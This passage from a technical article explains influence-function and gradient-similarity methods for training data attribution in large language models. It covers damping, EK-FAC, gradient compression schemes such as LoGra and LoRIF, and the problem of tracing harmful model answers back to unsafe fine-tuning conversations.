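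B changes from harmful to helpful at λ = 1.25 and overtakes A at λ = 6.5. As λ grows further, the curvatures matter less and the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product, so a heavily damped influence function is close to gradient similarity.

λ has no standard value. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their image network. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set λ separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's average curvature. In the example, that rule would give λ = 0.225, and B would still be harmful, with a score of −1.34.

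### Approximating the inverse with EK-FAC

For a model with 8 billion parameters, *G* has 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoided doing either by computing only the product of the inverse and the target's gradient. Their preferred algorithm, LiSSA, builds the inverse as a series. For a curvature of 0.5, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 1/0.5 = 2. The series converges more slowly in flatter directions, so stopping early has much the same effect as extra damping. LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient, and it must be rerun for every target.

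EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) does most of its work once per model. It treats each layer separately and ignores any interaction between layers. In a layer with *M* inputs and *P* outputs, a token's gradient for any one weight is an input activation multiplied by an output gradient. EK-FAC uses this structure as follows:

1. Run the model on a sample of training text. At each position, draw a next token from the model's own predicted probabilities and compute the gradients for it.
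2. For each layer, average the products of pairs of input activations to get an *M* by *M* matrix. Do the same with the output gradients to get a *P* by *P* matrix.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Pairing each eigenvector of one with each eigenvector of the other gives *M* × *P* directions for the layer's weights.
4. Measure the average squared gradient along each direction, and use it as the curvature there.
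5. For each target, divide the component of its gradient along each direction by the curvature plus λ.
6. Take the dot product of the result with the gradient of each training example.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the full curvature matrix would have about 281 trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have about 34 million between them, and the measured curvatures add another 17 million.

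An older method, K-FAC, skips step 4 and estimates the curvature along each direction by multiplying the two eigenvalues. This assumes that activations and output gradients are independent. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and the activation and output gradient are both 2 for one token and 0 for another. The average square of each is 2, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 2 × 2 = 4. The weight's gradient is 4 for the first token and 0 for the second, so its average square is 8, which is what EK-FAC measures. EK-FAC corrects the curvature estimates but keeps K-FAC's directions.

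Hong and colleagues tested these approximations on small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. The more accurate approximations consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the error came from K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. But Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from correcting the eigenvalues in GPT-2-type language models. The two results are hard to compare because the second study used compressed gradients and tested whether the methods found training text with a particular property. Accurate curvature may matter less for finding such text than for predicting the effect of retraining.

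Grosse and colleagues adapted EK-FAC to language models, including one with 52 billion parameters. They applied it only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. Their scores therefore miss any influence that passes through changes to the attention layers.

### What the damped estimate measures

Even if the inverse is accurate, the repaired formula no longer estimates leave-one-out retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the difference between the two into five parts:

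- Warm-start gap: retraining from scratch can lead to a different minimum from continuing to train the finished model.
- Proximity gap: damping keeps the parameters close to those of the finished model.
- Non-convergence gap: a model that has not converged keeps changing as training continues, even if nobody removes an example.
- Linearisation error: the formula assumes that the effect is proportional to the weight removed.
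- Solver error: algorithms such as LiSSA compute the inverse only approximately.

Bae and colleagues found that the three gaps accounted for most of the difference in every neural network they tested. The non-convergence gap was the largest for a two-layer language model. They use the term "gaps" rather than "errors" because the gaps come from asking a different question.

They name the quantity that the formula does estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To calculate it, they start from the finished parameters θˢ and look for new parameters θ that minimise

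average change in predictions − ε loss(*z*) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. It amounts to training on the finished model's own predictions instead of the real labels. The middle term favours a higher loss on *z*, and the last is the damping term. The PBRF therefore describes how the finished model would change if it became worse at one example while its other predictions and its parameters changed as little as possible.

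To compare the PBRF with retraining, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that recognise handwritten digits. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and three measurements of the effect on test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
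| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 examples, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.3, so the individual figures are imprecise. Random examples also tend to have very small effects, which are hard to rank. This may be partly why Koh and Liang found much better agreement when they tested the 100 images with the largest scores. Still, the estimates match the PBRF far better than they match retraining from scratch, where none of the five correlations is above 0.12.

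Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. They also point out that leave-one-out retraining is flawed when a model has not converged, because much of what it measures is the effect of training for longer. The PBRF is a reasonable guide for a developer who wants a list of conversations to inspect. It is a weaker guide to what would happen after deleting 97 conversations and retraining, because both the linearisation error and the warm-start gap grew as Bae and colleagues removed more examples.

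Good agreement with the PBRF is also only limited evidence that EK-FAC predicts the effects of real training. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF on models of up to 810 million parameters, but they did not test how well the PBRF itself reflects real training. They expect the PBRF to miss large reorganisations inside a model, such as the formation of new circuits.

### Correcting for fitting errors

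Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, respond differently to the problem of models that have not converged. They leave out the Hessian altogether and correct the dot product instead. Their method, Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA), averages the dot product over the model saved after each of *N* passes through the fine-tuning data. It then subtracts the dot product for the base model, before fine-tuning:

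DDA(*z*, *q*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ gᵢ(*q*) · gᵢ(*z*) − g₀(*q*) · g₀(*z*)

If the learning rate is constant, the average ranks examples the same way as TracInCP, so the subtraction is the main change. It is meant to remove similarity that comes from what the base model had already learned. A conversation and a harmful answer might have similar gradients before fine-tuning, for instance because they share a format.

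The subtraction could also remove real influence. The dot product at the base model approximates the effect of the first fine-tuning step, which TracIn would include in the example's influence. An example whose influence came mostly from that step could end up with a negative DDA score.

Wu and colleagues tested DDA by tracing false statements in a model's output back to training examples that contained false information. DDA achieved an average AUC of 91.64% and did better than BM25 and TracIn. This is good evidence that DDA can detect such examples, but not that its scores accurately reflect how much each example influenced the model.

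### Replacing the inverse with sampling

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, keep the curvature correction but avoid computing a Hessian. They sample many sets of parameters close to the finished model that fit the training data about as well. For each set, they record the loss on every training example and on the target. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, training on the example should lower the loss on the target. With the sign convention used for the other scores, the Bayesian influence function is

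influence(*z*, *q*) = covariance of loss(*z*) and loss(*q*) across the samples

This works because the samples reflect the curvature. They spread widely in flat directions and stay close together in sharply curved ones. If the loss is quadratic, the variance along each direction is inversely proportional to the curvature. In the two-parameter example, the variances would be 0.25 and 2. For small movements, the loss on B changes by 2*x* − 2*y* and the loss on the target by 3*x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are the changes in the two parameters. The covariance of these loss changes is 6 × 0.25 − 2 × 2 = −2.5, which matches the score from the inverse Hessian.

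Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by starting at the finished model and taking ordinary gradient steps with random noise added. An extra term pulls the parameters back towards their starting point. The method needs neither an invertible Hessian nor a converged model, and it can capture effects beyond the quadratic approximation. But the pull has the same role as damping, and its strength affects what the score means. Like the PBRF, the score describes changes close to the finished model, not a new training run.

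Kreer and colleagues compared the scores with the results of retraining on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The Bayesian method and EK-FAC had similar linear datamodeling scores, and both did better than plain gradient similarity. But the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling from language models.

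The Bayesian method's speed advantage depends on the task. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the photographs, where the network had only about 2 million parameters. The Bayesian method was about 100 times faster with the largest language models tested, but on just 400 training sequences and 18 targets. Each sample requires running the model on every example, so scoring 41,797 conversations with the 2,000 samples used in that comparison would take about 84 million runs. In conference slides, Kreer and colleagues (2026) give the method's current limits as about 3 billion model parameters and 50 million tokens.

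### Whether a ranking needs the correction

A developer who only wants to know which conversations to read first doesn't need the exact size of each effect. If the loss had the same curvature in every direction, the correction would divide every score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that the Hessian hardly affects influence scores. SimpleLoRIF, a variant of the LoRIF method, also drops the curvature correction.

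There are also practical reasons to leave out the correction. A poor estimate of the inverse Hessian can be worse than no correction, because it exaggerates the directions in which curvature is smallest and hardest to measure. Some scores already include a rough correction. The Adam adjustment in LESS, for example, scales down parameters whose gradients are usually large, and the loss often curves sharply along those parameters. A developer who wants to know which examples moved the model during training can use TracIn, which needs no inverse Hessian.

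But curvature varies greatly between directions in a neural network, so the correction can change the ranking. In the two-parameter example, it reverses the order of A and B. *Steering by Influence* (2026) argues that the correction favours examples linked to a specific concept over those that change the model broadly.

The correction also did better in experiments on language models. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF better than the plain dot product did, including on their 810-million-parameter model. The sequences EK-FAC ranked highest shared words with the target, while those the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to it.

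This comparison probably overstates the value of curvature. The PBRF penalises changes to the model's other predictions, so a method that includes curvature has a built-in advantage. Grosse and colleagues also used the dot product without normalising it, so long gradients may explain some of its poor results. Comparing EK-FAC with cosine similarity would have separated the effect of leaving out curvature from the effect of not normalising.

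The retraining results on CIFAR-10 are stronger evidence because they do not depend on the PBRF. Although they come from a small image network, they suggest that a developer who wants to predict the effect of removing data should include the correction if it is computationally feasible. The case for the correction is weaker when the goal is to find examples to inspect, since Pan and colleagues found most of their planted unsafe conversations without an inverse Hessian.

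## Compressing gradients for models with billions of parameters

All of these scores need a gradient for every training example, and a large model's gradients take up too much space to store in full. One gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at two bytes per number. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, and full gradients for that dataset from a model of this size would take about 15 petabytes. Compressing each gradient to 8,192 four-byte numbers, the length that LESS uses, would reduce the total to about 31 GB, which fits on a laptop.

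A developer could avoid storing gradients by recomputing all of them for each new batch of targets, as EK-FAC does. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate that tracing 256 outputs of an 8-billion-parameter model through a billion tokens this way would take 11,300 hours on an A100 GPU. At their quoted price of about $4 an hour, that comes to roughly $45,000. With compression, the developer computes each gradient once, stores a short version and reuses it for every later target.

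### Gradients of LoRA adapters only

A LoRA adapter is the product of two small matrices, *B* and *A*. If *G* is the gradient for the full weight matrix, then, apart from a constant factor, the adapter gradients are

gradient for *B* = *G* *A*ᵀ, and gradient for *A* = *B*ᵀ *G*

Rank-8 adapters on every linear layer of Llama-3-8B have about 21 million parameters. Their gradients take 42 MB per example, or about 39 TB for 939,343 examples, so they need further compression.

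If the developer fine-tuned the model with LoRA, the adapter gradients cover every weight that training could change. But if training changed all the weights, the adapter gradients miss every part of *G* that does not pass through *A* or *B*, so two examples could have similar adapter gradients but conflict in the missing parts. Choe and colleagues also point out that methods based on LoRA gradients apply only to fine-tuning, not to pretraining.

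Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, give some evidence that adapter gradients carry a useful signal. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions, aiming for good dialogue summaries. At each step they dropped the half of the batch whose gradients had the lowest dot products with the gradient of a sample summary, ranking examples separately in each layer. With LoRA, perplexity on held-out summaries (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) was 4.87 with selection and 6.31 without. When they trained all the weights and used full gradients, it was 5.11 with selection and 6.31 without. But they did not try dropping half of each batch at random. The models trained on everything were overfitting to the general instructions, so smaller batches alone might have helped.

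### Random projection and its error

A random projection replaces a long gradient with a few random weighted sums of its entries. The same weights apply to every example and to the target. In the earlier two-parameter example, the target's gradient is (3, 1) and B's is (2, −2), with a dot product of 4. Suppose the projection keeps one number, the sum of the two entries after multiplying each by 1 or −1 at random. If the multipliers match, the target becomes 4 or −4 and B becomes 0, so their product is 0. If the multipliers differ, the target and B become 2 and 4, or −2 and −4, so their product is 8. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 4, the true dot product, although no single projection gives that answer.

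To keep *k* numbers, a developer multiplies each gradient by a matrix *P* with *k* rows, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/*k*. The dot product of two projected gradients is then

*P*g(*q*) · *P*g(*z*) = g(*q*) · *P*ᵀ*P* g(*z*)

Each diagonal entry of *P*ᵀ*P* is a sum of *k* squares that average 1/*k*, so it averages 1. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of products of independent numbers, so it averages 0. *P*ᵀ*P* therefore averages to the identity matrix, so the projection preserves the dot product on average.

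For any particular *P*, the projected cosine has some error. When the true cosine is near zero, the standard deviation of the projected cosine is about 1/√*k*, however many parameters the model has. For *k* = 8,192, this is about 0.011, but in a large dataset some examples will probably have much larger errors by chance. The table shows an idealised calculation for a million examples whose true cosine with the target is exactly zero, assuming that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The storage figures are for 939,343 examples at four bytes per number.

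| Numbers kept | Storage | Typical error in the cosine | Highest cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.8 GB | 0.031 | 0.15 |
| 8,192 | 31 GB | 0.011 | 0.05 |
| 65,536 | 246 GB | 0.004 | 0.02 |

Halving the error takes four times the storage. With 8,192 numbers, a conversation with a true cosine of 0.06 would usually rank above all million unrelated examples, but one with a true cosine of 0.03 would typically rank below about 3,300 of them. The projection also puts two conversations with true cosines of 0.05 and 0.04 in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

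Real data departs from this calculation in two ways. First, every example shares the same *P*, so conversations with similar gradients have similar errors, and a group of near-duplicates can move up or down the ranking together. Second, gradients tend to share directions, so an irrelevant conversation may have a true cosine well above zero. A larger projection would not fix that, because the similarity is present in the full gradients. A developer can check for projection errors by recomputing the full gradients of the few thousand highest-ranked examples and reranking those examples.

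### LoGra's two-sided projection

Ordinary random projection also needs a lot of memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a projection to about 4,000 numbers, the projection matrix *P* would take 128 TB. Choe and colleagues found that two earlier projection methods ran out of memory on billion-parameter models, even on a GPU with 80 GB. Their method, LoGra, needs about 1 GB for its projection matrices.

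Like EK-FAC, LoGra uses the structure of a linear layer's gradient. With input activations *x*ₜ and output gradients *d*ₜ for token *t*, that gradient is

*G* = Σₜ *d*ₜ *x*ₜᵀ

LoGra shortens the two vectors with separate random matrices before multiplying them together:

*M* = Σₜ (*P*ₒᵤₜ *d*ₜ)(*P*ᵢₙ *x*ₜ)ᵀ = *P*ₒᵤₜ *G* *P*ᵢₙᵀ

The result is a random projection of *G*, but computing it doesn't require building *G* itself. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer reduced to 64 numbers on each side, the two projection matrices have about 524,000 entries in total. An ordinary projection to the same 4,096 numbers would need a matrix with 69 billion entries. In practice, LoGra adds something like a LoRA adapter to each layer, with an extra 64 by 64 matrix of zeros in the middle. The zeros leave the model's output unchanged, and the gradient of that middle matrix is *M*.

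Projecting a layer's inputs and output gradients separately is more efficient, but it can increase the error in the estimated cosine similarity. If two single-token examples have the same input to a layer but unrelated output gradients, their true cosine similarity in that layer is zero. Only the 64 projected output numbers distinguish them, so the typical error is 1/√64, or 0.125, compared with 0.016 for an ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers. This example is close to the worst case, because longer texts mix many inputs and errors from different layers partly cancel.

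Projection also makes the curvature correction practical, because it shrinks the curvature matrix along with the gradients. But a projection that preserves dot products on average does not necessarily preserve scores that involve an inverse matrix. Choe and colleagues argue that the error can still be small, because damping already reduces the contribution of directions in which the loss is nearly flat, so dropping those directions should change the scores little. This argument applies better to a version of LoGra that keeps the directions of highest curvature than to one that mixes all directions at random. The version that keeps high-curvature directions did better on two image tasks, but not with GPT-2, so Choe and colleagues used random projection for their largest models.

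In a test on one A100 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, LoGra's stored gradients took up 3.5 TB, several hundred times as much space as the text. LoGra then scored about 79,000 pairs of training sequences and targets per second, compared with 12 for EK-FAC, making it about 6,500 times faster. Much of that gain came from scoring 256 targets at once, while EK-FAC had enough memory for only four. With four targets at a time, LoGra was about 130 times faster. At its top speed, LoGra would take less than two hours to do the scoring that would take EK-FAC 11,300 hours, after a single pass of about 59 hours to compute and store the gradients.

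### LoRIF's rank-one storage

LoRIF compresses LoGra's output further. In the version that Reddy and colleagues use, SimpleLoRIF, the projected gradient of each layer is a 32 by 32 matrix, which has 1,024 entries. LoRIF stores only a column *u* and a row *v* of 32 numbers each, chosen so that their product is as close as possible to the matrix. That leaves 64 numbers per layer. The dot product of two such approximations is

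(*u*(*q*) · *u*(*z*)) × (*v*(*q*) · *v*(*z*))

so the computer doesn't need to rebuild either matrix.

Rank-one storage would lose nothing for a single token, whose gradient is already the product of a column and a row. The gradient of a whole text is a sum of many such products, and rank-one storage keeps only the strongest pattern in it. Suppose a projected gradient has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Its best rank-one approximation has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0), which keeps 90% of the squared size. But if the target's gradient is zero except for a 1 in the bottom-right corner, the dot product falls from 1 to 0. Random projection would get this dot product right on average, while rank-one storage always discards the weaker pattern, which could easily come from an unsafe sentence in a long, otherwise ordinary answer.

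Li and colleagues measured how much of the projected gradients' squared size a low-rank approximation keeps. A rank-one approximation kept 38% in GPT-2 small's attention layers and 30% in its multilayer perceptron layers. The figures were almost the same for OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, at 39% and 31%. They were higher for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, at 74% and 55%, though Li and colleagues do not attribute this to size alone. Increasing the rank from one to four raised OLMo's figures to 64% and 51% but required four times the storage.

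LoRIF also shortens the curvature correction. Even after the projection divides each side of a weight matrix by four, the curvature matrix for one large layer of GPT-2 small takes more than 80 GB. LoRIF keeps only the *r* directions in which the training gradients are strongest:

score = (1/λ) [g(*q*) · g(*z*) − Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ / (*h*ᵢ + λ)) (*v*ᵢ · g(*q*)) (*v*ᵢ · g(*z*))]

Here *v*ᵢ is one of those directions, *h*ᵢ is the curvature along it, and λ is the damping. The correction subtracts most of the similarity along directions that many training examples share. When *r* = 0, the correction subtracts nothing, and the ranking is the same as for the plain dot product.

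### Stopping after the last few blocks

Compressing a gradient saves storage, but computing it still requires a backward pass through the model, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. The backward pass starts at the last of the model's stacked blocks, and Reddy and colleagues stop it after four blocks. If each block has seven linear layers, as in the Qwen models, and each layer's gradient is compressed to 64 numbers, then each example requires 4 × 7 × 64 = 1,792 numbers. The compressed gradients for the full dataset take up about 7 GB.

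They chose four blocks by testing whether gradient similarity to the training data predicted which maths problems a model would newly solve after training. The ROC-AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and six or eight blocks added little. Using four blocks gave a reported speedup of 91.5%. The test is narrow because the blocks that matter for maths may differ from those that matter for unsafe behaviour. Choe and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that scores from only some layers do not capture an example's full influence.

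Reddy and colleagues processed all 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, but they computed the gradients with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. They then used the scores to filter data for larger models. Gradients from an 8-billion-parameter model would take roughly 13 times as much computation.

### What smaller gradients cost in accuracy

Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small, with 232,585 training sequences and 487 targets. The table shows the projected size as a fraction of the full gradient's size, before any low-rank storage. The last column shows fidelity, measured by the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

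| Method | Projected size | Storage | Time for all targets | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | full gradient, recomputed | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| Dot product | 1/64 | 575 GiB | 210 s | 0.06 |
| LoGra | 1/64 | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 1/16 | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.34 |
| LoGra | 1/256 | 144 GiB | 56 s | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/16 | 17 GiB | 26 s | 0.21 |
| LoGra | 1/1,024 | 36 GiB | 16 s | 0.14 |
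| LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/256 | 4 GiB | 3 s | 0.14 |

LoGra's score fell from 0.31 to 0.14 as storage shrank to a sixteenth. Even its smallest version kept about 83,000 numbers per sequence, ten times as many as the 8,192 in the idealised calculation. Fidelity can therefore drop a lot even when the error in the cosine is small. The curvature correction may be part of the reason, because it magnifies weak components of the gradient, where projection errors matter more. The plain dot product scored only 0.06 with the same stored gradients as the best version of LoGra, so projection was not the main reason for its low score.

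Rank-one storage discards much of the information in each gradient, but it can still be the best use of a fixed amount of space. With a projection to one-sixteenth of the full size, storing the whole projected gradients would take 2,298 GiB and give an LDS of 0.35. Rank-one storage takes only 17 GiB, but lowers the LDS to 0.21. LoGra needs 144 GiB to reach the same score because it saves space by using a much smaller projection.

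Most of the speedup comes from reading less data. In a separate timing test with 1,000 targets, LoGra took 211 seconds, 96% of which was spent loading gradients. Rank-one storage reduced the total to 11 seconds, and the shorter curvature correction reduced it to 7.

LoRIF hardly speeds up the initial pass through the data compared with LoGra. For OLMo-3-7B and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, preparing the stored gradients took 68 hours with LoGra and 68 to 72 hours with LoRIF. At the same projection size, LoRIF reduced storage from 1,639 GiB to 81 GiB and the time to score 1,000 targets from 782 seconds to 36. The faster scoring would make little difference to a developer tracing one harmful answer, because preparation takes almost three days. Li and colleagues also cut each example to 1,024 tokens, or 512 for the 70-billion-parameter model, so unsafe text beyond that point could not affect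 the example's score.

### Bergson and dattri-LLM

Two open-source libraries from 2026 implement these methods for large models. Bergson, by Quirke and colleagues, can store full or projected gradients for reuse and spread the work over several GPUs. It supports TrackStar, EK-FAC and methods that follow the whole training run. dattri-LLM supports plain gradient similarity, TracIn, LESS and EK-FAC, and can collect gradients from an existing training program without changes to its training loop.

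dattri-LLM can also save space without losing any information. Instead of a layer's gradient, it can keep the input activations and output gradients for every token. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, these take less space than the gradient if the text is shorter than 2,048 tokens. At 512 tokens they take a quarter of the space. The exact dot product is then

Σₜ Σₛ (*x*ₜ · *x*ₛ)(*d*ₜ · *d*ₛ)

where *t* runs over the tokens of one text and *s* over those of the other. Because this compares every pair of tokens, the cost grows quickly with length. The library estimates the cost of both approaches for each layer and uses the cheaper one.

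The Adam adjustment in LESS rescales each parameter separately, while a random projection mixes parameters together, so the adjustment has to come before the projection. LoGra's shortcut can't be used here because it never produces the separate gradient entries. dattri-LLM can instead keep a random selection of gradient entries and adjust only those.

Liu and colleagues compared the speed of dattri-LLM and Bergson on Qwen models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs and sequences of 512 tokens. For the plain dot product with a 14-billion-parameter model, dattri-LLM processed 49.9 sequences per second and Bergson 24.6. At those speeds, 939,343 sequences would take about 5 hours with dattri-LLM and 11 hours with Bergson. With the 110-billion-parameter model, dattri-LLM processed 6.9 sequences per second and Bergson 4.9. The gap was far larger for EK-FAC, but in that test dattri-LLM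 used projected gradients while Bergson computed curvature at full size.

These figures come from dattri-LLM's own developers, and its advantage shrinks under matched conditions. On a 410-million-parameter model with equal batch sizes and one target, dattri-LLM took 41 seconds to compute projected dot products and Bergson took 39. For full-size EK-FAC, dattri-LLM took 223 seconds and Bergson took 278.

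Liu and colleagues also measured how much projection reduces the scores' accuracy. They trained three models on 512 short sequences and measured the leave-one-out effects of 50 of those sequences on the loss for 64 targets. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between these effects and dattri-LLM's EK-FAC scores, with the scoring time in parentheses. The projected version kept 64 numbers on each side of every layer.

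| Model | Full size | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.70 (15 s) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.43 (447 s) | 0.42 (50 s) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.40 (3,444 s) | 0.30 (126 s) |

Projection made little difference with the two smaller models. With OLMo, it made scoring 27 times faster but reduced the correlation by a quarter. This may be because the 64 by 64 projection keeps a smaller fraction of each layer in a larger model. However, a single training run of 16 steps per model is not enough to establish a trend. Another method in the same test follows AdamW's training steps and keeps random gradient entries. Its correlation on OLMo rose from 0.44 to 0.63 when Liu and colleagues increased each random selection from 512 entries per layer to 8,192.

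## Long answers that mix safe and unsafe text

Most of the words in a harmful answer are harmless. Instructions for poisoning someone contain grammar, pleasantries and general chemistry as well as the dangerous details. A developer tracing such an answer would naturally use all of it as the target, so every word contributes to the target's gradient. If the harmless words outweigh the dangerous ones, ordinary conversations fill the top of the ranking. This loss of signal is called dilution, and it happens before any compression of the gradients.

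### How ordinary tokens dilute the gradient

The loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. For an answer *r* with *T* tokens,

g(*r*) = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on token *i*, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens. Five are unsafe, with gradients of length 3 that all point in one direction. The other 95 are ordinary, with gradients of length 1 at right angles to the unsafe direction. Suppose an unsafe training example has a gradient in the same direction as the unsafe tokens. The gradients of the five unsafe tokens add up to a vector of length 15. The length of the ordinary part depends on how closely its gradients align.

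If all 95 ordinary gradients share a direction, they add up to a length of 95. The cosine between the answer and the unsafe training example is then

15 / √(15² + 95²) ≈ 0.16

If the ordinary gradients point at random, they mostly cancel. Random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so the ordinary part has a length of only about √95, or 9.7. The cosine is then

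15 / √(15² + 95) ≈ 0.84

Dilution is therefore worst when the gradients of ordinary text share a direction, and it also grows much faster in that case as the answer gets longer. The table keeps the five unsafe tokens and changes only the number of ordinary ones.

| Tokens in the answer | Cosine if ordinary gradients share a direction | Cosine if they point at random |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
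| 100 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Real text presumably lies between these extremes. If the gradients of two ordinary tokens have an average cosine of ρ, the sum of *m* such gradients has a length of about √(*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ). Even a ρ of 0.01 lowers the cosine from 0.84 to 0.74 with 100 tokens, and from 0.56 to 0.27 with 500.

A low cosine does not by itself spoil a ranking, which depends only on how the training examples compare with each other. If every ordinary conversation scored close to zero, an unsafe one at 0.16 would still come first. But when ordinary tokens share a direction, ordinary training conversations probably share it too. A conversation whose gradient lies entirely along that direction has a cosine of 95 / 96.2 ≈ 0.99 with the harmful answer, so it ranks far above the unsafe example. The typical error from compressing gradients to 8,192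 numbers is tiny compared with the gap between these two scores.

The earlier finding that gradient similarity depends largely on the format of an answer gives some reason to expect that chat responses share a common gradient direction, whatever they are about. However, words such as "the" have small gradients because the model predicts them with high probability. This reduces dilution only if the unsafe words are harder to predict. They may not be when the target is the model's own answer, because a model mostly generates words to which it assigns high probability.

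A token's gradient depends on everything before it, so labelling each token as either safe or unsafe is also too simple. For example, the word "the" has a different gradient in a recipe for poison than in a recipe for bread.

### Replacing the answer with known unsafe examples

Pan and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for the unsafe conversations they had planted. At first, their LESS-style method, DABUF, used the model's harmful answers as targets. Looking at individual tokens, they found that words such as "poison" helped to identify unsafe training data, while words such as "the" mostly added noise.

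In response, they took a small set of training conversations that they had already verified as unsafe and ranked the rest of the data by its similarity to those, instead of to the model's answer.

The 41,573 ordinary conversations came from UltraChat, a collection of machine-written dialogues. The unsafe ones came from either ToxicChat, which supplied 97, or XSTest, which supplied 65. ToxicChat consists of messages that real users sent to a chatbot, and XSTest is a set of prompts for testing whether a model refuses the right requests. The table shows AUPRC, in per cent, for each kind of target.

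| Model | Source of unsafe examples | Model's answer as target | Verified unsafe examples as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ToxicChat | 4.7 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | XSTest | 35.4 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ToxicChat | 4.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | XSTest | 11.9 | 64.1 |

A random ranking would get a score equal to the share of unsafe examples in the data. Pan and colleagues put that share below 0.025%, but their counts give about 0.23% for ToxicChat and 0.16% for XSTest. The XSTest count is slightly uncertain. A recall of 86.4% in the top 100 corresponds to 57 out of 66 unsafe conversations, whereas 57 out of 65 would be 87.7%.

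With the larger shares, an AUPRC of 4.7% is about 20 times better than chance. It would still be of little use to the developer, who would have to read about 20 conversations to find each unsafe one. At 52%, about half the conversations would be unsafe. These are averages over the ranking, and unsafe conversations would usually be more common near the top.

The new targets helped in all four cases, but the old ones did much worse in some cases than in others. With Llama-3-8B, the model's own answers gave an AUPRC of 35.4% on XSTest and only 4.7% on ToxicChat. Dilution could explain the difference if the answers to XSTest prompts were shorter or contained a larger share of unsafe words. The XSTest conversations may also be more alike, which would make them easier to find with any target.

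### What the new targets measure

When the target is the model's answer, the scores estimate which training examples made that answer more likely. If verified unsafe examples replace it as the target, the model's answer is no longer used in the calculation. The scores then estimate which training examples would make the unsafe examples more likely, and so which ones have gradients similar to theirs.

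The two questions can have different correct answers. Llama-3-8B often gave unsafe answers even without the planted examples, so much of this behaviour had other causes. Some harmless-looking conversations may have made it more willing to comply. A ranking based on the model's answer could correctly place these conversations near the top, but AUPRC would count each one as a mistake. The score for the original targets may therefore be low partly because conversations that nobody had labelled unsafe did influence the model.

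Another advantage of the verified examples, largely separate from the removal of ordinary tokens, is that they come from the same source as the examples they are meant to find. People typing into a public chatbot phrase things in ways that UltraChat's machine-written dialogues don't, and a gradient can reflect that phrasing as well as the unsafe content. The ranking could be much worse if the training data contained unsafe conversations from a source the developer had never seen.

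The evaluation may also count the targets as successes. Pan and colleagues take them from the training set, 30 by default for ToxicChat, and do not say that they exclude those 30 when they calculate AUPRC. A target has an advantage in the search because its gradient is part of the average used for comparison. Even if the 30 gradients had equal lengths and were all at right angles to each other, each would have a cosine of 1/√30 ≈ 0.18 with their average, while an unrelated conversation would have a cosine of zero.

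To see how much this could matter, suppose the 30 targets took the first 30 places and counted as correct. AUPRC is roughly the precision at the rank of each unsafe example, averaged over all 97. The targets would therefore contribute 30/97, or 31 percentage points, of the 52.0% for Llama-3-8B. The other 67 unsafe examples would have an average precision of about 31%, inflated by the 30 correct results above them. If precision stayed at 31% down the list, removing the targets would leave an AUPRC of about 17%.

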